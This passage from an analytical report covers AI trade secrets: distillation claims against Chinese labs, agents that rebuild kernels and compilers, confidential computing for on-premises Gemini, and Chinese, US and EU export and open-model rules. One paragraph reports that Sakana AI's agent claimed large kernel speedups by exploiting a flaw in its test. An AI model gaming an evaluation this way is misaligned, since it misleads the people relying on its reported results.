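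Google has since become more careful about publishing its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. The short delay suggests Google expected many of these results to lose their commercial value quickly.

### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can also learn from a closed model by asking it questions and training on the answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed roughly 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The White House has since accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence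 with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Some critics, including Musk, called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking. Others doubted that the copying mattered as much as Anthropic implied. Nathan Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to have had much effect on its models. For comparison, Ai2's finetuning data for Olmo 3 contains about 2.25 million examples. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would be 7% of that number, and MiniMax's alleged exchanges would be nearly six times that number. Anthropic's figures don't show how much any of the three companies gained, which depends on what they asked and how they used the answers.

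These answers would be hard to treat as trade secrets, because Anthropic sends them to anyone who pays. Anthropic has a clearer complaint that the accounts broke its terms of use. Distillation also copies only part of what a closed developer keeps secret. The answers show how Claude reasons and writes code, and training on them can replace some expensive post-training. They contain nothing about how Anthropic schedules its chips, stores its KV caches or writes its kernels, so a rival would have to develop that software some other way.

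### AI agents that rebuild software

AI agents may now be that other way, at least for kernels. An agent can write a kernel, compare its output with that of a slow but correct version, measure its speed and try again, all without seeing a competitor's code. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported results from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to propose and test programs:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Result |
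|---|---|
| A matrix kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% |
| An attention kernel for GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Job scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity |

The scheduling result is directly relevant to trade secrets like those in Ding's case. But AlphaEvolve could test against Google's records of real jobs, while an outsider would have to simulate such jobs or run its own cluster.

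Results like these need careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agent had made some kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Because Sakana had published the kernels, outside users were able to discover that the agent had exploited a flaw in the test. Sakana acknowledged the mistake.

Agents can also rebuild much larger programs. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler for the C programming language. They worked for about two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

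That weakness matters a lot for serving engines. A compiler is useful if it is correct, and the agents could check theirs against public tests and GCC. With an engine, the valuable secret is usually its speed or low cost, so a correct but slow copy gives a rival nothing beyond what vLLM already provides for free. A rival can measure how fast Google's service answers, but not how many chips Google uses to reach that speed.

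Agents have improved a great deal since these experiments, and the secrets most at risk are those an agent can test in minutes, such as a faster kernel. A data mixture for pretraining may show its faults only after weeks on thousands of chips, and using an agent doesn't remove the cost of those chips. This gives developers another reason to guard their training recipes more closely than their kernels.

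### Installing Gemini in a customer's building

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on machines in the customer's own data centre. It comes in a form that stays connected to Google and an air-gapped form that needs no connection to Google or the internet. Customers can operate the air-gapped form themselves or have a contractor or Google do it. Google made Gemini generally available on air-gapped sites in August 2025 and offered a preview for connected ones. Early customers included government bodies in Singapore and the Japanese telephone company KDDI.

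The customer installs servers with Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, so Gemini's on-premises software doesn't need the TPU designs at issue in Ding's trial. An application sends a request to an address on the local network. Google's software checks the user's permissions, passes the request to a copy of the model and returns the answer. Unlike Mistral, Google doesn't publish its model's size, so buyers can't calculate how many long conversations will fit on a server and have to rely on Google's advice or on testing the system.

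Ordinary encryption protects a model on a disk or a network cable, but a GPU can't calculate with encrypted weights. At some point the machine has to decrypt them, and an administrator could then normally copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Google uses it on both processors and GPUs, with technology from Intel and Nvidia. The method generally works like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognise its signature.
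2. When the server starts, the processor creates a protected virtual machine. It encrypts this machine's memory with a key that administrators can't read. The GPU blocks outside access to its own memory, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.
3. The hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. If anyone has changed a single line, the fingerprint will be different.
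4. The chip signs the fingerprint along with a random number from whoever is checking it. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old, valid signature. This step is called attestation.
5. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If both are right, it releases the key to the weights.
6. The protected software decrypts the weights in memory and begins answering requests. If someone starts an altered version that would copy the weights to a disk, the fingerprint doesn't match and the key service refuses to release the key.

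Servers at an air-gapped site can't connect to Google for approval, so the key service has to run on site, with its own protection. Google has to approve each version in advance.

### What each side has to trust

The air gap protects the customer, because without an outside connection the software can't send records to Google, even if it was designed to. Confidential computing mainly protects Google's weights from the customer, though it can also stop the site's administrators from reading other people's prompts.

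| Risk | Main protection | What the party at risk has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google sees the customer's records | Air gap | The customer's own staff, and anyone who carries equipment out |
| The customer copies Gemini | Confidential computing and the contract | Intel's and Nvidia's chips, and the site's physical security |
| An administrator reads users' prompts | Protected memory and access controls | Google's software as well as the chips |
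| The model gives worse answers after an update | The customer's own tests | Google's engineers |

Google takes an unusual risk here because the customer has physical possession of the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, so the researchers could use patterns in the output to recover the key that signs attestations. An attacker with that key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermined the protection of Nvidia's GPUs.

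Intel and AMD don't design their products to stop such physical attacks. A government agency or bank would have little reason to attempt one and a lot to lose, so Google can probably rely on its contracts and choice of customers. Shipping the same machine to an unknown buyer would be much riskier. A confidentiality agreement also preserves Google's legal position, because breaching a duty of secrecy is an improper means under the statute, while taking apart a product bought without restrictions usually isn't.

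Confidential computing doesn't make the software inside it safe either, as the break-in at NEAR AI showed. Customers can't look for flaws in Gemini's engine because they can't read its source code. They can use attestation to confirm that the software is the version Google approved, but not that this version is free of flaws.

### What the customer can't inspect or change

A customer can connect Gemini to its own documents, write instructions for the model and control who uses it. The customer can't open the weights, load them into vLLM or remove a safeguard by training the model with its own code. It also can't see the training data, so it can't check whether its test questions were included. A Mistral Forge customer has more control, because it can train a model on its own data and keep the result.

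Faults are also harder to trace in Gemini than in Kimi. A company that runs Kimi can compare the exact prompt and token probabilities with those of a reference copy. A Gemini customer can't load a second copy into another engine, though it can send non-sensitive test questions to both its local model and Google's online service. Different answers may only mean that the two run different versions. If Google's engineers need to see the fault, they may have to visit the site, since the customer can't send logs that contain secret records.

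Google can deliver new software and models to a connected site over the network and manage most of the installation. At an air-gapped site, staff bring in a signed package, check it and install it through the site's own procedures. This gives the customer time to test each release, but its model may be months behind Google's online version, and security fixes take longer to arrive.

The customer also depends on Google for as long as it uses the model. It can't move the weights to another supplier's machines, and the contract determines whether it may keep running an old version after Google stops supporting it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model under Apache 2.0 can keep using it indefinitely.

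### OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a comparable packaged product when Google launched this one in August 2025. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had installed one of its closed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. That was a special arrangement with a heavily guarded government site, and a customer such as a hospital could not order the same thing. OpenAI also published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, so companies can run those models on their own servers without sealed hardware.

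Anthropic has supplied Claude for classified work, mainly through isolated government clouds that Amazon operates. These clouds keep the data off the public internet, but Amazon, not the customer, owns the machines.

Google had an advantage here because it already sold a cloud that customers could install on-premises, and had staff and partners to support it. The other two companies would have to build that business or rely on a partner such as Amazon or Microsoft. They may also not want their models to run on-premises. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, it insisted on a cloud-only deployment in which it would keep running its own safety systems. On a disconnected server, it could not have watched for misuse or changed those systems without the customer's help.

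## Chinese, American and European rules that favour published software

A company that installs private AI software on a foreign customer's servers, as Google does with Gemini, may need government permission. Companies often need no permission for software they have already published. China and the United States both relax their export controls for published technology, and the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of some openly released models from certain duties. A developer can benefit from all three sets of rules without publishing its whole training stack.

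### China's draft list of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), groups the AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

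The magazine 南风窗 went through the technical thresholds in an article by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The entries don't correspond exactly to the layers of a training stack, but the closest matches are:

| Software | Closest entry in the draft | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster tools and training framework | Recovering from faults in distributed training, scheduling communication, combining different kinds of chip | Clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators |
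| Post-training pipeline | Core technology of large models | A model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights or ranks in the world's top ten |
| Agent software | Planning, coordinating several agents, using tools | Several, such as supporting 200 outside tools and choosing the right one 90% of the time |
| Kernels and serving engine | None that the article mentions | None |

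China's rules are most explicit about cluster management software, and a Chinese company would need a licence to transfer its source code to a foreign buyer. DeepInfer probably falls below the cluster threshold, since DeepSeek's smallest efficient arrangement uses 128 GPUs. The post-training pipeline is harder to classify, because it's unclear whether a model's "core technology" includes the code used to train it or only the model itself.

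China has changed this catalogue in response to business deals before. In August 2020, three weeks after an executive order by President Trump, the ministry added personalised recommendation technology, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. 荣 thinks the case of Manus, an AI agent company, similarly influenced the new draft. Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta, but Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026.

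### Services, installations and open-source releases

The ministry's spokesperson explained the draft in an interview, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app receives only its answers, so the controls don't apply, but installing a restricted model on the customer's own servers abroad counts as an export.

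On-premises customers are therefore the most affected. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model with more than 2 trillion weights. A bank in Singapore could keep using it over the internet, but Baidu would need a licence to install it in the bank's building. The bank could download the open version of Kimi K3, which is also above the threshold, without such a licence.

The draft controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. A developer that wants to publish restricted technology later would need a licence, which the ministry would grant automatically. The spokesperson described this as 即报即出, roughly "cleared on filing". Companies would get the same treatment for computing centres that they own and run abroad and for joint research that uses foreign resources.

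Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies beforehand. The ministry asks for the exporter, the recipient, the technology, the purpose and the expected price. Exporters must decide for themselves whether the list covers their technology. The requirement began on the day of the announcement and includes exports already under way. It applies to sales of technology, licences for use abroad and takeovers by foreign owners.

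An open-source licence gives everyone abroad permission to use the code, so publishing listed technology seems to require registration too. Companies have evidently read the rule that way. On 22 October, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the ministry's announcement requires only registration.

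玉渊谭天 doesn't name the releases. DeepSeek had published DeepInfer two days earlier, so it may have been one of them. But the registration could equally have been for a model.

### Whether the list rewards early publication

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) distinguishes models already released, which are exempt, from future releases, which get automatic licences. If those licences really are automatic, a developer saves only some paperwork by publishing early, which wouldn't justify giving a valuable method to competitors.

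The greater benefit of early publication is protection against a change of policy, because the ministry can't make published code private again even if it stops granting automatic licences. Chinese developers had reason to worry about such a change, since Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The October draft doesn't restrict such access, but a later draft might.

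Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told 玉渊谭天 that once the rules take effect, companies will not be able to export technologies on the prohibited part of the list at all. The exemption for earlier publication could therefore determine whether these technologies can be released openly. But the prohibited AI technologies include software that writes and modifies malicious code, which a company shouldn't rush to publish.

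It is also unclear how the exemption applies when a developer describes a method in public but withholds the code, as DeepSeek has done with its KV cache management. If a listed technology were released this way, a foreign customer might argue that the method was already public and needed no licence. The ministry might answer that the code contains details the description leaves out. Liu and a colleague said companies now want clearer operating instructions. To be safe, a developer would have to publish the code itself, and probably each new version.

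### The American rule on published software

In the United States, published software is generally outside the Export Administration Regulations. Software counts as published if anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, so posting source code on a public website is enough. Developers don't normally have to register or apply for anything, so they have little reason to hurry to publish before a new control begins.

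This freedom partly results from a legal fight over encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued, arguing that source code is a form of speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999. It later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but by then the government was relaxing the rules.

Some exceptions remain:

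- **Encryption.** A developer that publishes code with non-standard encryption must notify the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. Serving engines normally use standard encryption for their network connections, so this seldom matters.
- **Weapons.** The regulations still cover certain files for making firearms with 3D printers or similar machines.
- **Assistance.** Americans may need a licence to support foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence, even if all the software they use is public.

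Code that a company shares only under a confidentiality agreement isn't published, so the US export regulations apply to it. Most private kernels and training code would probably fall into EAR99, the category for items with no specific entry on the control list. A kernel runs on a controlled chip, but it isn't software for designing or manufacturing one. Companies can send EAR99 software to most countries without a licence, but usually not to an embargoed country or to a company on the Entity List, which includes Huawei.

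An American engineer working on a shared project such as vLLM can therefore post a faster kernel for Huawei's Ascend chips in the public repository, where anyone, including Huawei's engineers, can download it. Emailing them an unpublished version would probably require a licence. This gives companies another reason to do their joint work in public.

The US government has tried to control weights more tightly than code. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. Four months later the department announced that it would rescind the rule. China's draft uses the same number of operations as one of its thresholds for models.

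### American restrictions on Chinese AI

Export controls limit what Americans send abroad, so they don't stop an American company from downloading Chinese software. The Chinese developer Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, for example, and Americans can still download its open-weight GLM models. Other rules restrict the use of Chinese AI, mostly in government:

| Restriction | Who has to comply | Does it reach open-source software? |
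|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek in Texas, New York, Virginia and other states | People using state government devices | They are aimed mainly at the app |
| Defence authorisation law of December 2025 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | It covers AI developed by DeepSeek, and its effect on separate kernels is unclear |
| Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles | Carmakers and importers | It generally exempts open-source software |

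The state bans address a risk from DeepSeek's online service, which sends users' conversations to China. A hospital that runs the same weights in vLLM on its own machines avoids this risk, although the model could still have hidden faults or biases.

The defence law is broader, because it also stops contractors from running DeepSeek's models on their own servers. It is harder to tell whether the law covers vLLM, which can use DeepSeek's kernels. A kernel that multiplies matrices is not an AI model, and it would do the same job for an American model. A defence contractor should still ask for written guidance before assuming that the Pentagon allows these kernels.

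The vehicle rule bars certain Chinese and Russian software from cars sold in the United States, but exempts open-source software that anyone may use, change and share. A company loses the exemption if it modifies the code for its own product and keeps the changes private. Inspectors and rivals can read only the public version.

In July 2026, the Trump administration considered a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would have gone much further than these rules. A ban that covered only models would not apply to engines such as DeepInfer, but DeepInfer would lose its purpose if Americans could not use V4.1-Flash.

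Hardware rules can also make legal software unusable. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. It named chips older than the Ascend 950, which DeepInfer supports. An American company can read and copy DeepSeek's Ascend code but should get legal advice before running it on an Ascend chip.

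### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, a group that includes practically every large language model. Article 53 gives their developers four basic duties and excuses the developers of some open models from the first two:

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including a description of the training process | Yes | No |
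| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |

Exempt developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, change and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The Act doesn't require the training code, data or recipe, whereas the Open Source AI Definition requires the complete training code.

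Mistral Small 4 has Apache 2.0 weights and a private training pipeline. Keeping the pipeline private does not disqualify the model from the Act's exemption, as long as it is below the threshold for systemic risk. Developers of exempt models can even disclose less about their pipelines than closed competitors, who must describe their training process to regulators on request.

The drafters reasoned that developers who publish their weights and architecture have already given other companies much of what the documentation would contain. Weights reveal very little about the training data, so the copyright and data duties still apply.

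### Systemic risk and paid models

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can argue otherwise. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

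for $N$ active weights and $D$ tokens. Two open models from earlier sections fall on opposite sides of the line:

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Inkling is so close to the threshold that the estimate can't settle its status, but its post-training would push the total higher. If it is above the line, Thinking Machines has to document its training for regulators despite the Apache licence. It also has to test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. (Security for the weights makes little sense after anyone can download them, so the tests before release matter most.)

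Publishing a dangerous model's weights helps outsiders examine it but doesn't make it less dangerous, and the developer can't recall the copies. The documents developers give regulators can stay confidential, so even developers of dangerous models don't have to publish their pipelines.

A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines extend this to indirect payment, such as requiring users to buy support before they can get the weights. Developers can sell optional services if the same model remains freely available without them, so Reflection's plan to sell services around Beam seems to be allowed.

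The guidelines also rule out licences that restrict use to research or non-commercial purposes, or that set special terms for companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

The best argument for the Act's stricter treatment of paid models is that a company selling a model has customers who depend on it and income to pay for documentation, while a university giving one away may have neither. The rule is not fully consistent with this argument, because a large company that releases free weights to attract cloud customers can still qualify for the exemption.

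### One lab under all three sets of rules

A hypothetical lab trains a mixture-of-experts model with 300 billion weights, 20 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The lab publishes the weights and its serving engine under Apache 2.0 and keeps its post-training pipeline private. If the lab is in China and the model ranks in the world's top ten, the draft list covers it.

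| | Published model and engine | Private post-training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| China | The lab registers the model's release now, or gets an automatic licence under the final rules. The engine probably isn't listed. | The lab can use it at home and sell the resulting model through an API. Installing it abroad may need a licence. |
| United States | Companies can generally download both, but some government bodies and contractors may not use the model. | American export rules generally don't apply to code written in China without controlled American technology. |
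| European Union | The lab needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The engine isn't a model, so it has no such duties. | The lab doesn't have to publish or document it. |

If the lab were American, it could publish the model and engine without applying to anyone. The American regulations would cover its private pipeline. The lab could probably send the pipeline to a bank in Singapore without a licence, but it would need one to send it to Huawei.

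If the lab published its engine without the weights, it would have all four duties in Europe, because the AI Act's exemption for models depends on publishing the weights. A company that supplies components for a high-risk AI system, such as some medical software, must normally sign an agreement to give the system's maker the information and help it needs. Article 25 exempts components published under an open-source licence, other than general-purpose models, so the lab would get the smaller benefit of not having to sign one for its engine. A hospital supplier that builds on the free engine therefore can't count on the lab's help unless it pays for a support contract.

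The lab's position would change most if it installed the pipeline on foreign customers' clusters, as Mistral does with Forge. In China, it would have to find out whether the pipeline counts as core technology of a restricted model. If it does, the lab would have to register each transfer now and apply for a licence once the rules are final. The automatic licences for open-source releases wouldn't cover the pipeline, because it is private. The lab could avoid these requirements by running the pipeline in China as an online service, as Thinking Machines does with Tinker in the United States, but customers would then have to send their training data to China.
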